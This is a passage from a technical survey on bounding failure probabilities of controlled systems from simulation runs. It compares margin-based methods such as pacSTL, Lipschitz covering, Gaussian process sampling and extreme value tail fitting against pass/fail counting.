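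Kim and Barber prove that a valid bound on the probability of crossing any fixed threshold yields a valid bound on the threshold for any fixed probability, and vice versa, so the cap applies to both kinds of statement. For example, a method that could show from 10,000 runs that all but a fraction 1e-6 of runs have a positive margin would also bound the failure probability at 1e-6.

Akella and colleagues tested the method on three known distributions, with 5,000 samples per trial, and the limit held in all 360 trials. This is a weak check because only the 90 trials at the strictest level, ε = 0.001, had an appreciable chance of failing, about 0.7% each.

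Their main example simulates the Robotarium, a testbed for groups of mobile robots. Three robots must each reach a random goal within 30 seconds while staying at least 0.15 m apart. They wanted a lower limit on the margin that would hold for at least 97.25% of runs, with confidence 1 − 1e-6, which requires 496 runs. They simulated 500, and the lowest margin was 0.0103. In 20,000 further runs, 0.13% fell below that value, well under the permitted 2.75%.

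They then repeated the procedure 50 times. The limit was correct every time, and at worst 1.14% of runs fell below it. But in one repetition at least one run failed badly, and the lower limit was −2.26. The guarantee became "97.25% of runs have a margin of at least −2.26", which is true but useless for a safety case. If that batch contained a single failure, a pass/fail analysis at the same confidence would still have bounded the failure rate at about 3.3%. A tester who expects occasional failures should fix a threshold of zero, or a higher rank, in advance.

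500 runs were again enough with six robots instead of three, as the theorem predicts. However, the starting positions and goals were drawn uniformly, so the percentages describe a share of the space of conditions, and a share of real trips only if real conditions are also uniform. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Guarantees Satisfying Temporal Logic Specifications* (2022) uses the same guarantee for controllers trained by trial and error.

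### Value-at-risk, conformal prediction and pacSTL

A limit of this kind is also called a value-at-risk, a term from finance. The value-at-risk of a cost at level 0.95 is the amount that the cost exceeds in only the worst 5% of cases. If the cost is the negative of the margin, a value-at-risk of −0.2 means that 95% of runs have a margin of at least 0.2.

Lindemann, Matni and Pappas (2022), in *STL Robustness Risk over Discrete-Time Stochastic Processes*, estimate it from the fraction of runs below each value, and make that fraction safe by an allowance of

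√(ln(2/δ) / (2N)),

where 1 − δ is the confidence. They assume a continuous distribution and point to ranked margins as the alternative when it isn't. Their example is the delivery robot from the previous section, with six paths and uncertain positions for the two areas it must avoid. With 6,500 runs per path and 99.9% confidence, three of the paths are practically tied at the 95% level, with margins of about 0.25. At the 97.5% level they separate: the limits are 0.19, 0.149 and 0.249. A pass/fail count at zero would not have shown this difference.

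The allowance in that example is 2.4%, so 97.5% was close to the strictest level the data could support. For 10,000 runs at 95% confidence, the allowance is 1.4%, so the method gives no finite limit for the worst 1% of runs, let alone the worst 0.03%. Reaching 0.1% would take about 1.8 million runs, compared with 2,995 using the lowest margin. The allowance is therefore unsuitable for rare failures, although the limits it gives hold at every level at once.

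Conformal prediction is a family of methods that predict a range for the next observation from the ranks of past ones. If N + 1 runs all come from the same distribution, each is equally likely to have the lowest margin, so the last run falls below the first N with probability at most 1/(N + 1). For N = 10,000 this is 1e-4, a third of 3.0e-4, but the two figures are not comparable because the conformal probability is an average over all the campaigns the tester might have run as well as over the next run. In a particular campaign, the fraction of future runs below the observed minimum can exceed 1e-4, and with a continuous distribution it does so in 37% of campaigns. The conformal probability is therefore not a valid bound in the sense used here.

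*pacSTL* (Krasowski, Dietrich and colleagues, 2025) leaves conformal methods out of its comparison for a similar reason. For the sets it needs, existing versions generally offer only this averaged guarantee. Its own guarantee has two levels, like that of the lowest margin. With confidence 1 − β over the test data, at most a fraction ε of future runs are exceptions. Such guarantees are called "probably approximately correct" (PAC), which gives the method its name.

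pacSTL starts from the trajectories. From one set of sampled runs it builds a region for each moment that should contain the system's state, and the regions together form a tube. A second set of runs shows how often trajectories leave the tube, which gives ε. For each comparison in the STL formula, an optimiser then finds the lowest and highest value inside the region at each moment, and the usual minimum and maximum rules combine these into an interval for the margin of the whole formula. Any run that stays inside the tube has its margin in the interval, so the guarantee for the tube carries over.

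In one experiment, a simulated quadrotor had to respect height and speed limits for five seconds. Krasowski and colleagues used 1,500 runs to build the tube and 1,500 to test it, with β = 1e-9. They also applied the same test directly to the margins.

| Method | Interval for the margin | Exceptions (ε) | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| pacSTL | 0.0350 to 0.1305 | at most 9.1% | 0.4 s |
| Directly on the margins | 0.0631 to 0.1195 | at most 2.2% | 6.6 s |

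The direct approach gives a narrower interval than pacSTL and allows fewer exceptions. Most of its 6.6 seconds went on simulating the runs, which pacSTL does only once, when it builds the tube. If the requirement changes, for instance to a higher minimum altitude, pacSTL needs no new runs. A tester using the direct approach could also rescore stored trajectories, but would then have a separate confidence statement for each requirement, whereas the tube's single statement covers them all. In 150,000 further runs, every margin stayed inside pacSTL's interval, so its 9.1% allowance for exceptions is very cautious.

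If the claim is only about failures, both figures are worse than the bound from a plain count. If none of the 1,500 test runs failed, the pass/fail bound at the same confidence is 1.4%. The margin methods use part of their data to locate both ends of an interval, but a safety claim depends only on which runs had margins below zero. pacSTL also assumes that starting conditions and disturbances keep the same distribution after the tube is built.

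### Carrying a claim from the simulator to the real system

A positive lower limit is more useful when the runs come from a slightly wrong simulator. Suppose that under the same conditions the simulated and real trajectories never differ by more than Δ. Each real margin is then at least the simulated margin minus Δ, by the distance guarantee from the previous section. So if all but a fraction ε of simulated runs have a margin of at least r, and r is larger than Δ, then at most a fraction ε of real runs fail.

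Controller A's bound of 3.0e-4 also holds on the real system for any gap smaller than 0.9. Controller B's lowest margin is under 0.01, so its bound of 3.0e-4 holds only for gaps smaller than that margin. For a gap just under 0.01, the tester would have to fall back on the 5.2e-3 bound from the earlier table. A pass/fail record can't support a claim across any positive gap, because runs that passed in the simulator may have passed by less than Δ. Here margins do replace runs of the real system, but only under an assumption about the size of the gap.

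Cleaveland, Lindemann and colleagues (2022), in *Risk Verification of Stochastic Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, work this out for a small racing car and an underwater vehicle that inspects pipelines. The underwater vehicle's detailed simulator was too slow to generate much data, so they fitted a simpler model and trained the controllers on that. They prove that the real system's risk is at most the model's risk plus Δ, for risk measures that rise by a constant when the cost rises by that constant, such as value-at-risk. Failure probability doesn't have this property. If 5% of simulated runs have margins between 0 and Δ, all of those runs might fail in reality, so the tester has to work from the margin limit instead.

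If one controller's risk in the model is at least 2Δ lower than another's, its risk on the real system is no higher than the other's. This result can determine which controller to deploy even when neither meets the target.

Everything then depends on finding Δ. Cleaveland and colleagues offer three ways. One uses Lipschitz constants for the dynamics, the sensors and the neural network, and follows the error from step to step. In simplified form,

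Δ(t + 1) = a · Δ(t) + b,

where a combines the Lipschitz constants and b reflects the difference in disturbances. If b is 0.01 and a is 0.9, the error never exceeds 0.1. If a is 1.1, the limit after 50 steps is 11.6, which no realistic margin would cover. The second way assumes that the controlled system is stable in a strong sense, so that a bounded difference in disturbances causes a bounded difference in trajectories, however long the run. Every stable linear system has this property, but for a neural network controller it usually has to be designed in or proved.

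The third way lets the gap vary at random and estimates it from data. If the gap exceeds Δ in at most a fraction η of runs, the real failure probability is at most ε + η. *Formal Verification of Safety Critical Autonomous Systems via Bayesian Optimization* (2020) has a theorem of this type. If the model's worst-case margin is large enough to absorb an error of a given size, and the model is accurate to within that error with probability 1 − λ, the real system meets its requirement with probability at least 1 − λ, so the guarantee is no stronger than the one on the model's accuracy.

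Margins save few samples when η must be estimated from data. Showing that η is at most 3.0e-4 without further assumptions takes about 10,000 pairs of real and simulated runs, and a tester with 10,000 real runs can count the failures directly instead. Cleaveland and colleagues acknowledge this and add that the two runs in each pair must share the same random disturbances, which is possible with two simulators but may not be with a simulator and a real vehicle.

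*Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* (2026) estimates, for each state and action, the gap between a deterministic model and the average output of a noisy simulator. The estimate holds over the whole state space with a stated confidence, using a Lipschitz constant to cover states between the sampled ones. A margin can account for this gap only after the average difference at one step is converted into a difference between whole trajectories.

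### Mean and variance

Another idea is to summarise the margins by their mean μ and standard deviation σ, and to argue that a mean far above zero makes failure unlikely. Cantelli's inequality, a textbook result, makes this precise for every distribution:

P(margin ≤ 0) ≤ σ² / (σ² + μ²) = 1 / (1 + k²), where k = μ/σ.

The proof uses the quantity (μ − margin + c)², for any c ≥ 0. When the margin is zero or less, this quantity is at least (μ + c)². Its average is σ² + c², so the probability of a margin of zero or less is at most (σ² + c²)/(μ + c)². Choosing c = σ²/μ gives the inequality.

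To reach 1e-6, k must be about 1,000, meaning the mean margin must lie about 1,000 standard deviations above zero. If the margins were normally distributed, 4.75 standard deviations would be enough, but that requires an assumption about the tail. Even matching the 3.0e-4 from 10,000 clean runs requires a mean 58 standard deviations above zero, and few controllers operating in varied conditions would have margins that uniform. No sharper inequality is possible from the mean and variance alone, because a distribution with two values, one common and one rare, attains the limit exactly.

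These figures also assume that the tester knows μ and σ. Estimating them causes the same problem as the textbook interval. If every passing run has a margin of 1 and no sampled run fails, the estimated standard deviation is 0 and Cantelli's formula gives a failure probability of 0. If the tester knows the range of possible margins, valid confidence limits for the mean and variance exist, but any bound built from them is subject to the same cap as every other procedure.

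A higher mean margin doesn't guarantee fewer failures. *Risk of Stochastic Systems for Temporal Logic Specifications* tested neural network controllers meant to keep a simulated car within 2.25 m of its path, with 1,000 runs each. After extreme values were clipped, the two best controllers had average margins of about 0.56 m and 0.43 m. The one with the higher average left the permitted band in 13.7% of its runs, compared with 2.5% for the other.

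## Bounds from a known limit on how fast the margin can change

The faulty twin of the previous section fails without warning. Conditions almost identical to ones that gave a margin of 0.9 suddenly give −1. A limit on how fast the margin can change rules such a system out. Let w be the list of numbers that fixes a run, and suppose that for any two lists

|ρ(w) − ρ(w′)| ≤ L · (distance between w and w′).

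L is the Lipschitz constant from disturbances to margin. It has to account for both how a gust or sensor error changes the trajectory and how that change affects the margin, whereas the perturbation property described earlier covers only the second effect. If someone has proved a value for L, the margins give valid bounds, sometimes from thousands of times fewer runs than counting needs.

### Clearing the conditions around a run

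If a run has a positive margin m, every w′ in the ball of radius m/L around the run's own conditions also passes, because the margin cannot fall below zero over that distance. Only conditions outside every such ball can fail, so the failure probability is at most the probability of the uncovered region. Given L, this bound holds with certainty, not just with 95% confidence. The runs don't have to come from the operating distribution, so the tester can place them on a grid.

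The difference in margins between controllers A and B now affects the bound. If L is 9, each run of controller A, whose lowest margin was 0.9, rules out failures within a radius of at least 0.1. For each of controller B's forty near misses, that radius is about 0.001 at most.

The number of runs needed depends on how many dimensions w has. Suppose each coordinate ranges from 0 to 1, m/L is 0.1 everywhere, and distance means the largest difference in any single coordinate. Each ball is then a cube with sides of 0.2, and five of them fit along each edge of the unit cube. Covering it takes 5² = 25 runs in 2 dimensions, 3,125 in 5 and about 9.8 million in 10. With straight-line distance, the balls are round and smaller, so covering the cube in 10 dimensions takes at least 3.9 billion runs. A run with one random gust at each of 50 time steps has 50 dimensions.

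Under a uniform operating distribution, 10,000 runs in 10 dimensions rule out failure in about 0.1% of the cube, so the upper bound on the failure probability is 99.9%. Counting 10,000 random runs without a failure gives an upper bound of 0.03%.

Partial covering still reduces the number of simulations if the tester combines it with counting. Showing a failure probability of at most 1e-6 takes about 3 million random runs with no failures. The tester can draw 3 million lists w but skip the simulation whenever w lies in a cleared ball, where the result has to be a pass. If the balls hold 99% of the probability, about 30,000 simulations remain. The pass/fail bound applies unchanged because the tester knows the result of every draw.

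*Recursive Estimation of a Failure Probability for a Lipschitz Function* (Bernard, Cohen and colleagues, 2021) presents an algorithm that chooses the runs one after another. Expressed in margins, it tests the centre of a cube with side s. No point of the cube is further than s/2 from the centre, so a margin above L·s/2 means the whole cube passes, and a margin below −L·s/2 means the whole cube fails. Otherwise the algorithm splits the cube into 2^d smaller ones, where d is the number of dimensions, and tests those. The cubes known to fail give a lower limit on the failure probability, and adding the undecided cubes gives an upper limit. In a one-dimensional example with a true value of 2.08e-3, four rounds of splitting gave a lower limit of 1.3e-3 and an upper limit of about 3.5e-3. The whole demonstration used 35 evaluations, whereas 35 random runs would have had a 93% chance of finding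 no failures.

They prove that for d of 2 or more the gap between the limits shrinks at least as fast as a constant times

n^(−1/(d−1)),

provided the operating distribution has a bounded density and the margin isn't too flat near zero. Halving the guaranteed gap takes twice as many runs in 2 dimensions and 512 times as many in 10. No algorithm can improve on this rate under the same assumptions. Their proof again builds a twin, this time a smooth one. They take a system whose margin touches zero along a whole face of the cube and construct another that agrees with it at all n tested points, yet fails with a probability of that order. This is the worst case. If the margin stays well above zero everywhere, the splitting stops early and the upper limit is 0.

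A tester who inherits old runs can't choose their conditions. *Optimal uncertainty quantification for legacy data observations of Lipschitz functions* (Sullivan, McKerns and colleagues, 2012) computes the lowest valid bound on the failure probability that such data support when the operating distribution is unknown. L alone doesn't help unless the runs clear every condition, since the distribution might put all its weight on an uncleared one. Adding a known lower limit on the mean margin does help, and a run with a smaller margin can then, surprisingly, give a lower bound. Suppose a single condition ranges from 0 to 1, L is 1 and the mean margin is at least 0.5. If a run at the midpoint has a margin of 0.5, the bound is 50%. If its margin is only 0.1, the bound drops to 17%, because no margin can then exceed 0.6 and failures must be rare for the mean to reach 0.5. In the paper's main physical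 example, only 2 of the 32 data points affected the bound.

### A bound from the average margin

Covering guards against a failure in any corner of the space, however unlikely the corner. When many independent disturbances act on the system, the mean margin can give a much lower bound. Suppose w consists of d independent standard normal disturbances, and L refers to straight-line distance. Write μ for the mean margin. Then

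P(margin ≤ 0) ≤ exp(−μ² / (2L²)) for μ > 0.

To derive this, build up the disturbances from a great many tiny independent normal steps, and after each step recompute the expected margin given the steps so far. This expectation starts at μ and ends at the actual margin. It can change by at most L per unit of disturbance, because the margin can. A step with variance h therefore moves it by a nearly normal amount with variance at most L²h. For a normal variable x with mean zero and variance v, the average of e^(−λx) is e^(λ²v/2). Multiplying these factors over all the steps, whose variances add up to 1, gives in the limit

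E[e^(−λ(margin − μ))] ≤ e^(λ²L²/2) for every λ > 0.

Whenever the margin is zero or less, the quantity inside the average is at least e^(λμ). The probability that the margin is zero or less is therefore at most e^(λ²L²/2 − λμ), and choosing λ = μ/L² gives the bound e^(−μ²/(2L²)). The number of disturbances does not appear in this formula.

The tester doesn't know μ, only the sample mean of n independent runs. That sample mean is itself a function of all nd disturbances, and its Lipschitz constant is L/√n. The same argument shows that it exceeds μ by more than

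L · √(2 ln(20) / n)

in at most 5% of campaigns. Subtracting this amount from the sample mean gives a lower limit on μ, and putting that limit into the formula gives a valid bound at 95% confidence. (If the limit is negative, the bound is 1.)

With 100 runs, the correction is 0.245L. A sample mean of 5L then gives a lower bound of 4.755L on μ, so the bound on the failure probability is exp(−4.755²/2), or about 1.2e-5. Pass/fail counting would need about 243,600 runs without a failure to support the same claim.

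| Sample mean of 100 runs | Bound on the failure probability | Clean runs needed by counting |
|---|---|---|
| 2L | 0.21 | 13 |
| 3L | 0.022 | 132 |
| 4L | 8.7e-4 | 3,456 |
| 5L | 1.2e-5 | 243,600 |
| 6L | 6.4e-8 | 46.7 million |

Counting 100 clean runs bounds the failure probability at 0.030, so the mean margin gives a smaller bound only when it exceeds about 2.9L. Above that, the advantage grows very quickly. Extra runs add little. With a sample mean of 5L, 10,000 runs give a bound of 4.2e-6, and no number of runs brings it below 3.7e-6. For a claim of 1e-6, Cantelli's inequality required a mean about 1,000 standard deviations above zero, while here a mean of 5.3L is enough if μ is known.

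A similar result, McDiarmid's inequality, covers independent disturbances that aren't normally distributed. Let D₁, D₂ and so on be the most that each disturbance can change the margin on its own, and let D be the square root of the sum of their squares. Sullivan and colleagues state that the failure probability is at most exp(−2μ²/D²), where μ is the mean margin. *Building a Framework for Predictive Science* (2012) stresses that certification then needs only two numbers, the mean performance and D. If each of 50 disturbances can shift the margin by up to 0.1, D is 0.71, and a mean margin of 1.86 supports a claim that the failure probability is at most 1e-6. Allowing for all 50 acting in the worst direction at once would take a margin of 5. *Uncertainty Quantification of Material Properties in Ballistic Impact of Magnesium Alloys* (2022) uses the inequality with a correction for an estimated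 mean. *Optimal Uncertainty Quantification* (2010) points out that such inequalities are valid but don't give the lowest bound the same information allows.

If the dynamics are known as well, a single run can be enough. *Feedback Motion Planning for Stochastic Nonlinear Systems with Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) starts from a tube around the noise-free trajectory that contains the noisy one with probability 1 − δ. It then tightens every comparison in the STL formula by the width of the tube. If the noise-free run satisfies the tightened formula, a noisy run satisfies the original with probability at least 1 − δ. If the comparisons have Lipschitz constants of at most 1, a noise-free margin larger than the tube's greatest radius is sufficient. The difficult part is then proving that the tube contains the noisy trajectory with the required probability, rather than running the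 system.

### Proving L for a neural feedback loop

All of these bounds need a proved L, or an equivalent such as D or the tube. Proving one is the hard part for a neural network controller. The network's own Lipschitz constant isn't enough, because any difference between two runs feeds back through the control loop at every step.

Suppose each pass through the loop can enlarge a difference by at most 10%. Over 50 steps, a disturbance at the start can grow by a factor of 1.1^50, or about 117. If disturbances arrive at all 50 steps, the constant L from the whole list of disturbances to the final state is √(1 + 1.1² + 1.1⁴ + … + 1.1⁹⁸), or about 256. If each pass instead shrinks differences by at least 10%, L stays below 2.3 however long the run lasts. For a position disturbance with a standard deviation of 1 cm per step, a mean margin of 5L is 11.5 cm for the shrinking loop and 12.8 m for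 the growing one, which is more spare gap than any car-following controller keeps in ordinary traffic.

These are worst-case figures. The real loop may enlarge differences in a few states and shrink them in most, but the proof has to hold for all of them. The standard way to bound a network's constant multiplies the bounds of its layers, so four layers with a bound of 3 each give 81, even if the network never amplifies a difference that much. Overestimating L loosens the final bound quickly because L is squared in the exponent. In the example with a sample mean of 5L and a bound of 1.2e-5, proving an L twice as large as necessary makes the same sample mean only 2.5L and raises the bound to 0.079, and an L ten times too large raises it to 0.97.

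Some systems have no finite L. For example, an arbitrarily small change in an image can switch an object detector between reporting a pedestrian and missing one, which changes the braking distance. Sullivan and colleagues acknowledge that a global Lipschitz constant is unknown in many applications, and suggest weaker conditions, such as a limit that applies only between nearby points. *Safety Verification of Nonlinear Stochastic Systems via Probabilistic Tube* (2025) calls a Lipschitz condition on the dynamics standard in applications. That is fair for many physical models, but with a neural network in the loop, someone has to establish the constant, and it has to be small enough to use.

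The steepest slope between any two runs is only a lower limit on L, because a narrow trough between tested conditions can be much steeper. Multiplying this slope by a safety factor of two or ten doesn't make the resulting bound valid. Any procedure that estimates L from the runs and then computes a bound uses only the runs, so the cap from the previous section applies. If the procedure often yields the claim "below 1e-6" after 10,000 random runs, its stated confidence is wrong for some systems.

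### Gaussian process models of the margin

Many testers make a less strict assumption and treat the unknown margin function as a random draw from a Gaussian process, which is a probability distribution over functions. After some runs, the process gives a predicted margin and a standard deviation for every untested condition. For a deterministic system, the standard deviation is zero at the tested conditions and grows with distance from them. Settings called hyperparameters, chiefly a length scale for each condition, determine how quickly it grows. Like L, these settings express how fast the margin is assumed to change, but they make a sharp dip between two runs improbable rather than impossible. If the predicted margin at some condition is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.25, the model gives a 97.7% probability of a pass there.

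In *Active Sampling for Closed-loop Statistical Verification of Uncertain Nonlinear Systems*, Quindlen, Topcu and colleagues (2017) fit such a model to STL margins and use it to choose the next tests. They pick conditions where the predicted probability of a pass is close to 50%, and spread out each batch so that its runs don't duplicate one another. They compared this with random sampling and two established rules, one that picks conditions where the model's standard deviation is largest and another, called expected model change, that picks conditions where the predicted margin is closest to zero. They repeated each comparison 100 times and measured error as the share of conditions on a fine grid that the model labels wrongly.

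| Case | Conditions varied | Total runs | Error reduction against largest deviation | Error reduction against expected model change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive controller, bounded tracking error | 2 | 350 | 24% | 35% |
| Same controller, three timed requirements | 3 | 1,050 | 35% | 33% |
| Aircraft autopilot, altitude held within 35 feet | 4 | 500 | 37% | up to 50% |

In the autopilot case the final error was below 3%, on a grid of 937,692 conditions.

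*Active Sampling-Based Binary Verification of Dynamical Systems* (Quindlen, Topcu and colleagues, 2017) is the yes/no counterpart to this work. It trains a support vector machine, a standard classifier, on pass/fail labels alone. The test used the same kind of adaptive controller, with two uncertain parameters and 250 runs. The classifier mislabelled 2.58% of conditions, and failures mislabelled as safe made up 1.30% of all conditions. Penalising that error five times as heavily eliminated it but raised the total error rate to 9.50%.

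The 35% in the table compares methods that ran on the same Gaussian process with the same margins, including expected model change, which comes from the yes/no work. It therefore doesn't measure the gain from using margins in place of labels. The two papers' error rates don't measure it either, because the papers tested different ranges of conditions with different numbers of runs. The clearer benefit of margins is that the model's predictions come with confidence levels. Among predictions with more than 95% confidence, the error rate was much lower than overall. The yes/no classifier needs a separate validation set to estimate confidence. Its training runs cluster near the boundary between passing and failing, so cross-validation on them overstates the error. Even if none of 250 validation runs is dangerously mislabelled, the true rate could still be as high as 1.2% at 95% confidence.

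Smoothness can also reduce the number of runs needed when no margins are used. *Active and sparse methods in smoothed model checking* (Piho and Hillston, 2021) fits a Gaussian process to yes/no outcomes from stochastic models used in biology and epidemiology. For these models, the probability of satisfying a requirement provably varies smoothly with the parameters if the transition rates depend smoothly on the parameters and polynomially on the state. In an epidemic example, the method used 1,440 runs spread over the parameter space to reproduce a probability surface that had taken 800,000 runs to map point by point. Most of the probabilities in that example were far from zero, which makes estimating them much easier than bounding a rare failure.

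*PART-X* (Pedrielli, Chotaliya and colleagues, 2021) estimates the failing share of the space itself. Its algorithm resembles that of Bernard and colleagues, but uses a Gaussian process in place of L. It fits a separate model in each region, so a jump in the margin in one place doesn't distort the predictions elsewhere. It classifies a region as passing if the model's cautious lower prediction stays above zero throughout, and as failing if the upper prediction stays below zero throughout. It splits undecided regions, directs new runs to where the predicted margin is low, and can reopen a region when later runs contradict its label.

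The test used a simulated F-16 with an automatic ground-avoidance system and varied the initial roll, pitch and yaw. The aircraft had to stay above zero altitude for 15 seconds. Each of the 50 repetitions was limited to 5,000 runs. For comparison, uniform random sampling used 250,000 runs, apparently in each repetition.

| Starting altitude (ft) | Part-X estimate of failing share | Repetitions in which Part-X found a failure | Random sampling estimate | Repetitions in which random sampling found a failure | Lowest margin Part-X found (ft) |
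|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,300 | 6.9e-4 | 50 | 6.8e-4 | 50 | −38.5 |
| 2,338.0 | 4.9e-6 | 35 | 2.3e-6 | 15 | −0.45 |
| 2,338.2 | 4.2e-6 | 23 | 7.8e-7 | 6 | −0.25 |
| 2,338.4 | 3.3e-6 | 4 | 0 | 0 | −0.04 |
| 2,338.5 | 3.1e-6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.06 |
| 2,350 | 4.0e-9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 11.6 |
| 2,400 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 61.7 |

At 2,300 feet the Part-X and random sampling estimates agree, and Part-X's interval is about eight times narrower. Part-X also finds rare failures more often, but its estimates of very small failing shares are less convincing. Between 2,338.0 and 2,338.5 feet, the lowest margin rises steadily from −0.45 to 0.06, which suggests that failures disappear at about 2,338.44 feet. Yet the estimated failing share falls only from 4.9e-6 to 3.1e-6 over that range. At 2,338.2 feet it is more than five times the random sampling estimate. These errors are on the cautious side, but they might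 not be on another system. The published intervals reflect the spread among the 50 repetitions, so they would not reveal an error common to all of them.

Pedrielli and colleagues prove limits on the volume that Part-X misclassifies. The proofs assume that the margin is smooth within regions, that the first runs produce a model that passes cross-validation, and that the hyperparameters are known. In practice, the algorithm estimates at least some of the hyperparameters from the runs. In earlier work, Quindlen and colleagues objected to assuming that hyperparameters are known, and found that prediction errors can grow as data accumulate if the hyperparameters stay fixed at poor initial values.

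Even with the assumptions granted, the guarantee is weak at realistic budgets. The probability that the misclassified volume stays within tolerance is at least a product with one factor per classified region, and each factor is at most

1 − (ln(1/α) + 2 ln n + 1) / n,

where n is the number of runs in the region and α is a chosen error level. With 40 runs and α = 0.05 the factor is 0.72, and ten such regions bring the guaranteed probability down to 3.5%. The failing share is also a share of volume, and it equals the failure probability only if the operating distribution is uniform over the tested ranges.

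A tester can estimate p by averaging the predicted probability of failure over any operating distribution. If the system were a random draw from the Gaussian process, with the right hyperparameters, this estimate would be correct on average over all such draws. But a valid bound has to hold for the particular system under test, and that system's margin could have a narrow trough between the tested conditions even if the model assigns such a trough almost no probability. Estimates from Gaussian process models therefore have no guaranteed coverage, however smooth the margin looks in the data.

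## Extrapolating to failure by fitting the tail of the margins

Tail fitting uses only the margin of each run, whereas the methods of the previous section also use the run's conditions. The tester assumes that the margins' distribution follows a known formula, estimates the formula's parameters from the runs, and calculates the probability of a margin below zero.

### What the right formula would be worth

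Suppose the margins are normally distributed with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The failure probability then depends only on k = μ/σ, the number of standard deviations between the mean and zero:

p = Φ(−k),

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. For p = 1e-6, k is 4.75.

The tester estimates k by dividing the sample mean by the sample standard deviation. With n runs, the standard error of this estimate, meaning its typical deviation from the truth, is about

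√((1 + k²/2) / n).

The 1 comes from uncertainty about the mean, and the k²/2 from uncertainty about the standard deviation, which matters more the further the mean is from zero. At k = 4.75 the standard error is 3.5/√n. Near that value, a small change in k produces a relative change in p 4.95 times as large, so the relative error of the estimated failure probability is about 17/√n, compared with 1,000/√n for counting. The number of runs needed for a given accuracy grows with the square of these coefficients, so the normal model needs about 3,300 times fewer runs. For a relative error of 10%, that means 30,000 runs instead of 100 million.

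Under the same model, if the margins from 10,000 runs have a sample mean five sample standard deviations above zero, the failure probability is at most 3.9e-7 with 95% confidence. This bound is valid for any system whose margins are exactly normal.

A small departure from normality can make the estimate much too low. Suppose that in one run out of 1,000, perhaps because the road is wet, the margin comes from a normal distribution with the same mean but twice the standard deviation. If the ordinary runs fail with probability 1e-6, the true failure probability is 9.7e-6, almost ten times higher. The fitted mean and standard deviation hardly change, so the estimate stays close to 1e-6. Testing for normality doesn't help much, because only about ten of the 10,000 runs come from the wider distribution. Of those, only one or two lie more than three ordinary standard deviations from the mean, along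 with about 27 ordinary runs.

The normal fit fails here because ordinary runs determine its parameters, but the failures come from rare ones. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with unusually large or small observations, is used to fit a curve to only the worst runs. *On Safety Validation of Automated Driving Systems using Extreme Value Theory* (Åsljung, 2017) illustrates the theory's purpose with a sea wall that has to last 100 years when the sea-level records cover only ten.

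### Block minima and near misses

The older version of the method divides the runs into blocks of equal size and keeps only the lowest margin from each. (Textbooks work with the largest values, so the tester reverses the sign of the margin before using their formulas.) If the distribution of these minima settles into a stable form as the blocks grow, after suitable shifting and rescaling, that form is the generalised extreme value distribution. The probability that no margin in a block falls below m is then approximately

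exp(−(1 + ξ(c − m)/s)^(−1/ξ)),

where c sets the location, s the scale, and ξ is the shape parameter. Setting m to zero gives the probability that a whole block passes. For blocks of b runs, the failure probability of one run is approximately (1 + ξc/s)^(−1/ξ) / b.

Åsljung explains that the block size is hard to choose because small blocks have minima that are not extreme enough for the formula, which biases the estimate, while large blocks leave few minima to fit. Blocking also wastes data. If 200 of 10,000 runs are near misses and the tester forms 100 blocks of 100 runs, about 13 blocks contain no near miss and contribute an ordinary run instead. The other 87 blocks contribute one near miss each, so the other 113 near misses go unused.

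The newer version keeps every run with a margin below a threshold u. The quantity it models is the *excess*, the distance x = u − margin by which a near miss falls below the threshold. In 1975 Pickands showed that, under weak conditions, the excesses approach a single family of curves as the threshold moves towards the worst margin the system can produce. Belzile and Davison (2026), in *Choosing the Threshold in Extreme Value Analysis*, give the formula for this family, the generalised Pareto distribution:

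P(excess > x, given a near miss) = (1 + ξx/σ)^(−1/ξ),

or e^(−x/σ) when ξ is 0. From here on, σ is the scale of this curve, in the same units as the margin.

When ξ is positive, the tail decays slowly, as a power of x, and has no end. When ξ is zero, it decays exponentially. When ξ is negative, the tail ends at x = σ/|ξ|, and the formula gives any larger x a probability of zero.

The theorem's condition concerns how much the margin drops with each tenfold step in rarity, from the margin that one run in 1,000 falls below, to the one for one run in 10,000, to the one for one run in 100,000, and so on. The ratio of each drop to the one before must approach a constant, 10^ξ. With ξ = 0, successive drops eventually become about equal. With ξ = 0.14, each is eventually about 1.38 times the one before, and with ξ = −0.14, about 0.72 times. Most textbook continuous distributions meet this condition,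 but margins may not if many runs share the same value, as can happen with yes/no predicates.

Meeting the condition is not enough for a safety claim, because the theorem describes a limit at the worst possible margin and the tester has to stop at a positive threshold u. The faulty twin from the discussion of distribution-free bounds can satisfy the condition, for example if its failures have margins spread evenly between −2 and −1. Its tail then has a shape parameter of −1 near the worst margin, −2, but the near misses above zero do not reflect that shape. So the tester also has to assume that a single generalised Pareto curve describes the margins from u down through zero.

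Given that assumption, the failure probability is the fraction of near misses multiplied by the fitted chance that a near miss crosses zero:

p = (number of near misses / n) · (1 + ξu/σ)^(−1/ξ).

The usual way to choose σ and ξ is maximum likelihood, which picks the values that make the observed excesses most probable. Road-safety researchers apply the same formula to measures such as time to collision, as in *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts Using Machine Learning-Based Microsimulation* (Liu, Prato and Markkula, 2026).

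### From 200 near misses to a failure probability

Suppose 10,000 runs all pass, 200 of them have margins below a threshold of 1 m, and the fitted tail has a scale of 0.1 m and a shape of 0. The chance that one of these near misses has a margin below zero is e^(−10), or 4.5e-5. Near misses make up 2% of the runs, so the estimated failure probability is 9.1e-7, which is 330 times lower than the pass/fail bound of 3.0e-4.

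The comparison is between a very uncertain estimate and a valid bound. Belzile and Davison give the large-sample standard error of the shape ξ as (1 + ξ) divided by the square root of the number of near misses, which here is 1/√200, or 0.071. The table shows the effect of moving the shape two standard errors in either direction while keeping the scale at 0.1 m.

| Shape ξ | Chance that a near miss crosses zero | Failure probability | Compared with the pass/fail bound |
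|---|---|---|---|
| −0.141 | 0 | 0 | no failures at all |
| 0 | 4.5e-5 | 9.1e-7 | 330 times lower |
| 0.141 | 2.0e-3 | 3.9e-5 | 8 times lower |

The fitted tail with the negative shape ends at a margin of 0.29 m, short of failure, while the positive shape reduces the 330-fold gain to about 8-fold. All three curves fit the data reasonably well because they differ mainly where there are no runs. If the tail is exponential, the lowest of the 200 margins is typically about 0.4 m, so the curve from there to zero is extrapolated.

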